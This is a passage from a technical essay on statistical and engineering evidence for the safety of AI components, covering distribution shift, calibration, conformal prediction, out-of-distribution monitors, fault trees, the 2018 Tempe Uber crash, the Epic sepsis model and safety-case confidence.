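The technique works well only if the engineers know which conditions are dangerous. A single miss in ordinary weather would count as $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$ and triple the estimate. The chance of seeing such a miss among 50,000 ordinary conflicts is about 5%, so most runs would omit that contribution and a few would exaggerate it. The weights also have to be right. If heavy rain actually accounts for 2% of conflicts, the true miss rate is about twice the estimate.

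*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that surrounds a self-driving car with realistic traffic and estimates how often it crashes. In about 6,000 test episodes, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about 4.2 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers. This result is useful even if the simulator is imprecise, because no plausible error in the traffic model could explain such a large difference.

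The test could not measure how often a camera network misses pedestrians, though, because the simulator gave the planning software the true positions of all objects and the true state of the traffic lights. Testing a camera network in simulation requires artificial images that cause the same mistakes as real ones, which are much harder to produce than realistic traffic. A simulated downpour, for example, may lack the reflections that cause mistakes in real rain. EASA's concept paper says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for instance at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope.

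For very low failure rates, the rule of three also applies to validating the simulator. Suppose engineers recreate real conflicts in the simulator and check whether the detector gives the same answers as it did in the real ones. If the answers differ in one conflict in 10,000, the detector's real miss rate could be ten times the limit without this showing up in the simulator. To show with 95% confidence that the answers differ in fewer than one conflict in 100,000, the engineers would need about 300,000 real conflicts without a disagreement, as many as they would need to test the detector directly.

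## Whether the guarantees hold when operating conditions change

A test over 300,000 conflicts, real or simulated, measures the detector's miss rate under the test's conditions, but the cars on sale will encounter other conditions. The manufacturer may enter a rainier market, a supplier may change the camera lens, or a new type of wheelchair may become popular. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use.

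Each guarantee depends on its own assumption about future inputs.

| Guarantee | Assumption about future inputs | Example of a change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Answers with a given confidence are right as often as they were in the calibration data | Fog lowers accuracy but not confidence |
| Conformal coverage | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | More of the driving happens at night |
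| Measured failure rate | Each situation is as common and as difficult as in the test | Heavy rain becomes more frequent |
| Generalisation bound | New data come from the same source as the old | A new lens blurs the edges of the image |
| Proof | The input lies in the proved region | A pedestrian takes one step |

A detector's failure rate can change a lot when only the operating conditions change. In the earlier heavy-rain example, the overall miss rate rises from $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ if the share of conflicts in heavy rain increases from 1% to 3%.

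A proof still holds when some situations become more or less common. If a collision-avoidance network is proved never to advise "clear of conflict" for a certain region of inputs, that remains true however often aircraft enter the region. When the network has five numerical inputs, software can instantly check whether the current situation is inside the region. When the input is a camera image, it would nearly always fall outside the proved regions, because they are so small.

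### Confidence under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty on data increasingly unlike the training data. The tests on photographs used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the distortion increased. With no correction, the median calibration error (ECE) across the distorted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was 10.2%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 7.2%, and an ensemble of ten networks reduced it to 3.2%. In the worst quarter of the distorted sets, the error was at least 12.9% with temperature scaling and 5.3% with the ensemble.

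The ensemble's advantage did not carry over to every task. On online advertising data, it had a slightly higher median error than a single uncorrected network, and temperature scaling was worse than both. In a test with DNA sequences from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent network designs, unlike older ones, were underconfident on familiar photographs, and that their calibration often improved under distribution shift. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence. Correcting the networks on familiar data removes the underconfidence that offsets this rise. For one of them, EVA, the calibration error under the most severe distortion was 3.4 percentage points higher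 with temperature scaling than with no correction.

Artificial distortions may not resemble real changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used mostly natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners and different geographic locations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models gave the best results. However, methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so an engineer has to decide which matters more before knowing how much conditions will change.

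Pretraining a model on the kind of images it will see in use does not reliably keep its confidence calibrated when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial images. On two sets of colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and encoders pretrained on everyday photographs had nearly the same calibration error in clear conditions, a little over 2%. Under heavy simulated cloud, the error rose to 44% for the specialised encoders and 25% for the general ones. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that a rule to abstain at low confidence let nearly every answer through.

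*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a method for reducing calibration error under covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. When networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches, the method reduced calibration errors of more than 55% to below 15% in many cases, though the remaining errors were still large.

### The Epic sepsis model

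Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Sepsis prediction models are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but Andrew Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 when they tested it on patients at the University of Michigan in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had the condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs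 from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations.

Distribution shift probably explains only part of this gap. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could partly detect what doctors already suspected. Its developers also defined sepsis differently from the outside researchers. These problems would have inflated the original figures even if every hospital had been identical.

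The second version came out in 2022. The main change, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is that hospitals train the new model on their own data instead of all using the same fixed coefficients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84.

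Even with local training, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To identify 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases using Emory's threshold. Between 74% and 87% of the patients above the threshold did not have sepsis.

The 60% also leaves out some of the earliest cases. On the developer's advice, the team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model identified only about 42% of cases there, which a hospital could not tell from the AUROC alone.

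### Repairs for conformal prediction

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can correct for it. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration case a weight $w$, equal to how much more common that kind of input is now than it was in the calibration data. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ receives the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

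The new case gets the remaining share, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the shares of all scores up to and including it total at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose 10% of the calibration conflicts happened at night, but 50% of conflicts now do. Weighting each night case by 5 and each day case by about 0.56 restores the guarantee, but it then depends mostly on the few night cases. By a common rule of thumb, 999 weighted calibration cases are only about as informative as 360 unweighted ones. With an error allowance of $10^{-5}$, a finite threshold at night requires about 500,000 calibration conflicts instead of 99,999.

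The method assumes covariate shift and known weights. In practice, engineers must estimate the weights, and Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès showed that the guaranteed coverage then falls by half the average error in them. An average error of 0.02 lowers the guarantee from 99% to 98%. For a situation absent from the calibration data, such as the unfamiliar wheelchair, the weight is infinite and the method has no data to reweight.

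Adaptive conformal inference does not need to know what changed. Isaac Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021 for predictions that arrive one after another. The software adjusts its working allowance $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the reported set did not contain the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the size of each step. With a target $\alpha$ of 1%, 99 correct predictions cancel the caution added by one error. If the software starts at the target and $\gamma$ is 0.005, the error rate over $T$ predictions differs from 1% by at most $199/T$, however the data change. At ten images a second, this bound falls below 0.1 percentage points after about five and a half hours.

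This guarantee limits only the long-run average error rate, so all the errors could come in the first minutes of a storm. The method also needs the true value after each prediction. A laser scanner may be able to supply the distance to a pedestrian a moment later, but a detector that misses a person gets no such correction. With an allowed error rate of $10^{-5}$, the method would detect that conditions had become dangerous only after a miss, which is the event it should prevent.

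Another approach accepts a weaker guarantee that depends on the size of the shift. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event (the total variation distance). A miss is an event, so

$$\text{miss rate in service} \le \text{miss rate in the test} + d.$$

Barber and colleagues proved limits of this kind for conformal prediction in 2022. The inequality needs no assumption about what changed, but it is very strict for rare failures. If 12% of conflicts happen at night instead of 10%, and nothing else changes, $d$ is 0.02, which is 2,000 times the detector's limit.

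Measuring the change as a ratio is more useful. If no kind of conflict becomes more than $k$ times as common, the miss rate cannot rise by more than a factor of $k$. In the example with heavy rain, $k$ is 3 and the miss rate rises by a factor of 2.8. A manufacturer that expects such changes could require the miss rate before launch to be at most a third of the permitted rate. The bound does not cover kinds of conflict that never occurred in the test, because no finite $k$ applies to them.

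### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The repairs fail in new situations, so many engineers add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was built for. SMIRK's check that an image resembles the training data is one example. Some methods use the network's confidence, and others measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training images. Still others use an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

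Cima and colleagues explain why such tests cannot give a definite yes or no. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so engineers usually compare a much shorter summary, such as its brightness and contrast. If the summaries of new images have the wrong distribution, the images do too, but the images can also have the wrong distribution when their summaries match. For example, a clear daytime picture of the unfamiliar wheelchair could have ordinary brightness and contrast.

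In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to approach the best possible detection of every kind of unfamiliar input, however many examples it gets. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If the operational design domain includes light mist but excludes fog, for example, the same picture could come from either. Fang and colleagues also identified conditions that make learning possible, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, and the network is flexible enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this result to help in practice.

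OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, shows a similar divide between easy and hard cases. The leading methods that required no retraining had an AUROC of about 95% when the unfamiliar images were very different from ImageNet photographs, but a little under 80% when they were similar. At that level, the methods rated a familiar image as stranger than an unfamiliar one about one time in five. The wheelchair is probably closer to the hard cases, since most of the picture is an ordinary road.

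Monitors that flag unfamiliar images can also raise false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. At ten images a second, the other 5% would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of failure, because a detector may recognise a person in a strange costume but miss one in a grey coat on a familiar street.

### Monitoring the limits of the domain

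A car can measure its operating conditions and compare them with the limits of its operational design domain. This is easier to explain and audit than judging whether an image looks strange. Cima and colleagues recommend also measuring properties of the image itself, such as brightness. They note that image conditions caused problems when Google introduced software for diagnosing eye disease in clinics.

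In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) develop a monitor of this kind for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes to measurable conditions. They divide each condition into bands. Heavy rain, for example, begins at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest fog has visibility below 60 metres. While the car drives, a network of linked probabilities (a Bayesian network) combines these measurements with evidence about the data and the model, and estimates how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

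They also use simulated drives to refine the limits automatically, and the results show why people need to review those limits. Under one published rule, the car is outside its domain above 43.79 km/h. Under the next, which has otherwise identical conditions, the car is inside its domain above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 centimetres an hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore classified as both inside and outside. A manufacturer could catch this contradiction with a simple consistency check, but a limit that is wrong without contradicting another rule would be harder to spot.

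Even perfect limits on operating conditions would not help with the wheelchair, because the light, rain, fog and speed could all be within range when it appears. Checking conditions moment by moment also misses changes in how often each condition occurs. Every rainy hour is permitted, even if there are three times as many as expected. Detecting such a change requires records from the whole fleet.

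*CUBICS* uses such records to update estimates of how often each situation occurs and how reliable the component is in it. It also tracks the remaining uncertainty. With two possible outcomes and $N$ observations in a situation, this is usually $2/(N+2)$, which is 100% before any observations and 2% after 98. A car could slow down in situations with too little evidence, even if no failures have occurred there. The method depends on someone having defined the situations sensibly.

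### Evidence after a software update

An update has the reverse effect of a distribution shift, since the conditions stay the same but the model changes. Engineers have to redo proofs and calibration, but some of the evidence from measured failure rates may survive, depending on how differently the two versions behave. If they give different answers in a share $r$ of conflicts, then

$$\text{new miss rate} \le \text{old miss rate} + r.$$

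Suppose the old version's miss rate is known to be at most $5 \times 10^{-6}$, half the limit. The new version then meets the limit if the disagreement rate $r$ is also at most $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 600,000 conflicts without a disagreement. These can be recorded conflicts, so the test requires computing time instead of new driving.

The recordings work as a test only if the developers did not use them to train the new version. After an accident, images of the missed wheelchair are among the most valuable training data the manufacturer has, but if it trains on them, a correct answer on them is weak evidence. Reusing the same recordings repeatedly also makes the test weaker. Replaying them is less informative for a new braking controller than for a detector, because different braking would have changed what happened next.

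Another option is shadow mode, in which the new version runs in customers' cars without controlling them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet 10,000 conflicts a day and reach 300,000 in a month. Engineers could examine every case in which the two versions' outputs differ. But if both fail to detect the same person, the comparison won't reveal it, so this method is much better at finding faults the new version introduces than those it shares with the old one.

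The assessor can still use the old version's record. In the conservative Bayesian calculation, initial confidence in the new version shortens the required test, but the assessor needs a reason for that confidence. A small change to one rule might provide a reason. Full retraining can alter the response to any pedestrian, so repeating only the night tests would be risky after retraining a detector to improve its performance at night.

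Local training gives each hospital its own version of the sepsis model, so Emory's results are direct evidence about Emory's model and only indirect evidence about Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally performed worse, and less consistently, in outside tests than in the company's own figures. It recommends that hospitals validate these models locally. The same advice applies each time a hospital retrains its model. Some medical regulators now approve plans for such updates in advance.

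### Testing whether monitors give enough warning

Supporters of monitoring can accept that no guarantee covers every future condition, as long as the system notices when a guarantee has lapsed. Benchmarks with distorted photographs are weak evidence for this, because researchers choose the distortions and the detector has no deadline. A prospective test in service would be much stronger:

1. Before the test, engineers fix the monitor, its threshold and the warning time that the system needs, for example two seconds for a car.
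2. The system records every alarm.
3. Investigators find failures from sources that do not depend on the monitor, such as crash reports, other sensors or later diagnoses.
4. They count how many failures had an alarm early enough to act on, and how often alarms occurred when nothing went wrong.

If the monitor raised a timely alarm for all of 30 failures, we could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of such failures. Showing with the same confidence that it would catch at least 99% takes about 300 failures, again all with timely alarms. A pedestrian detector that only just meets its limit would take 300 million hours of driving to produce 30 misses, so the test would have to use near misses or a less reliable component.

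Hospitals could run this test much sooner. The four health systems recorded 7,401 visits with sepsis, and the model misses about 3,000 of them at a threshold that identifies 60%. Researchers could add a monitor for unusual patients and check whether it flags the missed cases more often than the others. If it doesn't, the monitor gives no useful warning of the model's failures, even if its benchmark score is excellent.

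## Whether limits on a component limit the risk of the whole system

Perfectly predicting when a car's pedestrian detector will fail is not enough to predict whether the car will stop. The radar may detect a person the camera misses, or the braking controller may not brake enough for a person both have detected. Safety engineers have long combined the failure rates of parts into a failure rate for the whole system. This method works if they know how the parts' failures are related, which is hard to establish for AI components.

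### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and branches down into its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them must happen together. In the tree that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance draw for their self-parking car, the top event is a collision with injury.

Suppose that the hypothetical car now has a radar as well as its camera. The top event is that the car fails to brake in a conflict. Below it, an OR gate joins two causes: both sensors miss the person, or the brakes fail. An AND gate joins the camera's miss and the radar's miss. If the camera misses 1 conflict in 100, the radar misses 1 in 1,000, and the misses are independent, the probability of both is

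$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5}.$$

Two sensors that are each far too unreliable alone would together meet the limit. But small probabilities under an OR gate add up, so if the brakes fail in one conflict in a million, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, slightly above the limit.

Engineers like this calculation because it reduces testing. Showing a joint rate of $10^{-5}$ directly takes about 300,000 conflicts without a double miss. In 30,000 conflicts, they would expect about 300 camera misses and 30 radar misses, which is enough to estimate both rates. They then assume that the misses are independent instead of collecting the rest of the evidence.

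Without that assumption, the two rates establish very little. The probability of a double miss could be anywhere in the range

$$0 \le P(\text{both miss}) \le \min(10^{-2}, 10^{-3}) = 10^{-3}.$$

At the top of this range, the camera fails every time the radar does. The limits on the two components therefore guarantee only that the system's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the target.

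### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate components for one shared reason. Mud may cover both sensors, or a loose connector may cut the power to both. Suppose that 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the radar. The joint rate is then

$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.0099 \times 0.001 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4},$$

eleven times the target. A radar with a tenth of the miss rate would barely help, because the shared cause alone contributes $10^{-4}$. A test of 30,000 conflicts would probably reveal the problem, since engineers would expect about three double misses instead of 0.3. But if only 0.1% of camera misses had a shared cause, the joint rate would still be double the target, and the test would usually show no double misses at all.

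Misses can also coincide when nothing disables both sensors. Some conflicts are just harder, for instance because the person is small and partly behind a parked car. Suppose that 10% of conflicts are hard. The camera misses 9.1% of these and 0.1% of the easy ones, while the radar misses 0.91% and 0.01%. The overall rates are still 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the joint rate is

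$$0.1 \times 0.091 \times 0.0091 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.0001 \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-5}.$$

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar pattern in conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same images probably also tend to fail together. Adding a radar to a camera protects against shared failures better than adding a second network, because radar depends on different physics, but software that interprets both signals can reintroduce a shared fault.

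### Misses in successive images

The same error affects calculations over time. At SMIRK's limit of 7% misses per image, the earlier figure of about $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for five in a row assumed independence. Suppose instead that after one miss, the chance of missing the next image is 90%. The probability of five in a row is then

$$0.07 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.046,$$

which is about 27,000 times higher. The average run of misses lasts ten images, or one second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres.

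Engineers can avoid the problem by counting misses per conflict instead of per image. They can also add tracking software, which stores an object's past positions and fills short gaps in detection. Tracking works only if the software identifies successive detections as the same object, and the software involved in a fatal accident in 2018 failed to do this.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

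The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before briefly labelling her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane, when she was walking steadily into the car's path.

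The software first recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid needless stops after false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits they had set, and in such cases the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

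The delay in predicting her path was decisive. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Within Uber's limits on braking, it needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software had correctly predicted her path at that moment, the car could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre.

Two other safeguards were missing. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with this system on, assuming ideal sensors and varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The system avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The employee supervising the car had been looking down for about five of the last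 six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The company had also made these failures more likely. About five months earlier, it had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked videos of the drivers, and the group had no safety division. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. It trained drivers to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

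| Part of the system | What happened | Would a failure rate for that part have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar found her 5.6 seconds before impact | No, because this counts as a success |
| Classification | The software never labelled her a pedestrian | Yes, if the test included people pushing bicycles |
| Path prediction | Each new label erased her earlier positions | Yes, if testers used the software's changing labels and not the correct ones |
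| Braking logic | It waited a second, then chose a gradual slowdown | No, because it followed its design |
| Backup braking | Uber had switched it off | No, because it worked when active |
| Human supervision | The driver was looking down | Only if Uber had measured drivers' attention |
| Company practice | One driver, few checks, no safety division | No |

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. A very low miss rate for the classifier would probably have prevented this crash, but no one could have learned from that rate that one mistake by the classifier could defeat every later safeguard.

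### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Systems theorists regard this as typical. Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since the early 2000s that many accidents happen when components that all meet their requirements interact badly. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that unfolding the legs triggered the touchdown sensors, and the software then shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors registered a real movement and the software followed its instructions, so a fault tree that covered only component failures would not have included this sequence.

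Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the controllers in a system, including people, and the commands and information that pass between them. For each command, analysts ask how it could cause harm if it is missing, given, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Asking how a missing brake command could cause harm leads analysts to the one-second delay in Uber's system. They find another flaw when they ask what the driver would know during that second, because the car did not alert her when the delay began.

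Supporters of quantified risk can fairly reply that a fault tree can include events that are not malfunctions, such as "the software delays braking", if someone thinks of them. They can also reply that a systems analysis can identify a dangerous interaction without showing whether it happens once in a thousand conflicts or once in a billion. Engineers need that frequency to decide whether a delay that prevents needless emergency stops is worth its risk. Crash rates for whole vehicles, like Waymo's, include bad interactions even when nobody has identified them, but they take a lot of driving to measure.

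The two approaches work well in sequence. Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing and testing the whole system first, then examining the AI component in detail, and studying how statistical guarantees carry over from one level to the other. The system analysis determines which component failures matter, which must be known before setting sensible limits on them.

### Runtime assurance

Some designs do not need a strict limit on the AI component. In runtime assurance, the network controls the machine while a simple monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects a problem, it switches control to a simple fallback, such as an emergency brake. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and do not have to prove anything about the network. Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, around 2001.

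The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. For a car at speed $v$ with a reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, the last safe distance from a stationary object is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, $d$ is about 15 metres. If the monitor always brakes before the gap falls below this distance, the car will stop in time whatever the network outputs.

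A safety system that can override the controller works well when the danger is easy to measure. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. The same arrangement suits a neural network that steers a drone or plans a robot's movements.

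A monitor is less effective for the pedestrian detector because it also has to detect the person. A laser scanner could trigger braking for any solid object in the lane without classifying it. In Tempe, the laser scanner placed the woman partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Full braking needed about 21 metres, so a monitor that reacted within a third of a second could have stopped the car in time. But such a monitor might also brake for steam or a plastic bag, and Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

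A safe fallback is also not always available. A warehouse robot can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. A pilot who loses a landing aid can usually climb away and try again, unless the aircraft is short of fuel. An insulin pump can return to a preset dose for a while, but a program that suggests a diagnosis has no equivalent setting. When there is no safe fallback, engineers have to rely on another system that can do the job, possibly less well, or set stricter limits on the AI component.

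A person is often the fallback when an automated system fails, but NTSB cites research showing that operators detect failures less reliably as failures become rarer. Suppose that a driver needs to intervene in 1 conflict in 1,000 and fails to do so one time in ten, a combined rate of $10^{-4}$. If better software cuts the need for intervention to 1 in 10,000, but the driver becomes so inattentive that half the interventions fail, the combined rate is $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The tenfold improvement in the software has only halved the system's failure rate.

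### How a safety case joins unlike evidence

A safety case is an argument that combines evidence with no common unit, such as a proof about the braking controller, a crash count, training records and a judgement about drivers' attention. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to a British committee in the 1970s, which observed that detailed safety rules encouraged thoughtless compliance and quickly went out of date. Operators instead had to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. Offshore oil, railways and defence later adopted the method.

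The top claim for the hypothetical car might be that it fails to brake for a pedestrian at most $10^{-7}$ times per hour within its operational design domain. Narrower claims about the sensors, the braking controller and the brakes support this claim, each with its own evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds a "sideclaim" to a step wherever the reasoning depends on a condition. For example, the step that multiplies the miss rates of the camera and radar needs a sideclaim that their misses are independent. A reviewer can then ask for evidence that mud will not block both sensors.

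Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what evidence measures from what it means. "The detector missed nobody in 300,000 recorded conflicts" is a measurement. "The detector will miss at most one conflict in 100,000 on the road" is a useful claim, which follows only if the recordings represent the road and the cars run the tested version. To judge how well the evidence supports a claim $C$, they suggest measures such as

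$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)},$$

where $E$ is the measured result and $\neg C$ means that the claim is false. Suppose that a good detector misses one conflict in a million and a bad one misses one in 50,000. A test of 30,000 conflicts without a miss is only about 1.8 times as likely with the good detector, so it is weak evidence. With 300,000 conflicts, the ratio is about 300. A heat map that looks equally sensible for both detectors has a ratio of 1 and supports neither conclusion.

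### Calculating confidence in the whole argument

An assessor may also want a single figure for confidence in the top claim. The simplest method is to multiply the confidence figures for the claims below it. With 20 independent claims at 99% each, the product is about 82%. If the claims might be related, a more cautious method is to add up the doubts, which total 20% here and leave confidence of at least 80%. Both methods give lower figures for longer arguments, and multiplication can lower the figure when evidence is added. If a test and a separate code analysis each give 90% confidence in the same claim, multiplying them gives 81%, less than either alone. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both methods but no longer do so for general use.

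Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined twelve more elaborate techniques and found counterexamples to nine. For two of the other three, the original papers gave no worked example that the researchers could replicate, and for the third, the example was not a suitable basis for a counterexample. They stayed close to the inventors' own examples so that nobody could blame the strange results on misuse of the techniques.

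In one example, an argument contains 19 well-supported claims and one with almost no support, yet the total is still high. In another, a technique averages 95% confidence in one claim and 50% in a second to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% raises the result to 90.9%, although the evidence has not changed. A third technique gave about 90% confidence in a system's safety when there was 99.9% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when that confidence fell to 0.01%.

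The inventors had done little to show that their techniques worked in practice. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help justify putting a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond by doing the calculation last. Reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound, then look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. They must resolve each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. An argument with an almost unsupported claim would fail before anyone calculated a number. In the third example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the list of hazards, which lowers the result from 89.9% to 0.009%. They dismiss the splitting example as contrived, because ten small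 tests would each justify less confidence than one large test.

This is a reasonable answer to the extreme cases, but it is less convincing for a claim that reviewers accept with 80% confidence. If 19 other claims were at 99%, the simple average of all 20 would be about 98%, and the weak claim would hardly show. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, though they expect reviewers to notice it while assessing each claim. They treat the numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. Their new calculations are also not the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

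Two methods apply to individual AI components rather than whole systems. *CUBICS* covers one component at a time and leaves combining several to future work. It describes a complete statistical model of a whole driving system as infeasible. Even within one component, it multiplies beliefs about conditions such as rain and wind as if they were independent. If each occurs 10% of the time, that gives 1% for both together, which is too low if storms usually bring both. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's method computes a score while the car drives, but that score applies only to the object detector.

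Confidence in the argument still affects the risk, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining them:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}} R_{\text{ok}} + (1 - P_{\text{ok}}) R_{\neg\text{ok}}.$$

$P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if it is, and $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ is the risk if it is not. Suppose that the safety case claims a rate of $10^{-5}$ per conflict because the camera and radar fail independently, and that an assessor is 95% confident in this. If the claim is wrong in the worst way, and the camera misses everyone whom the radar misses, the rate is $10^{-3}$. The overall estimate is

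$$0.95 \times 10^{-5} + 0.05 \times 10^{-3} \approx 6 \times 10^{-5},$$

six times the limit. If a better camera reduced the claimed rate to $10^{-6}$ but the assessor still had a 5% doubt about independence, the estimate would fall only to about $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

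## What regulators require and what they have approved

The detector's limit of one miss in 100,000 conflicts is invented, and regulators have not set such a limit for most AI components. The evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on the sector and on the legal status of the documents that apply. A regulation binds everyone it covers. Guidance describes a way of complying that the authority will accept, but an applicant can propose another. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and drafts are not binding.

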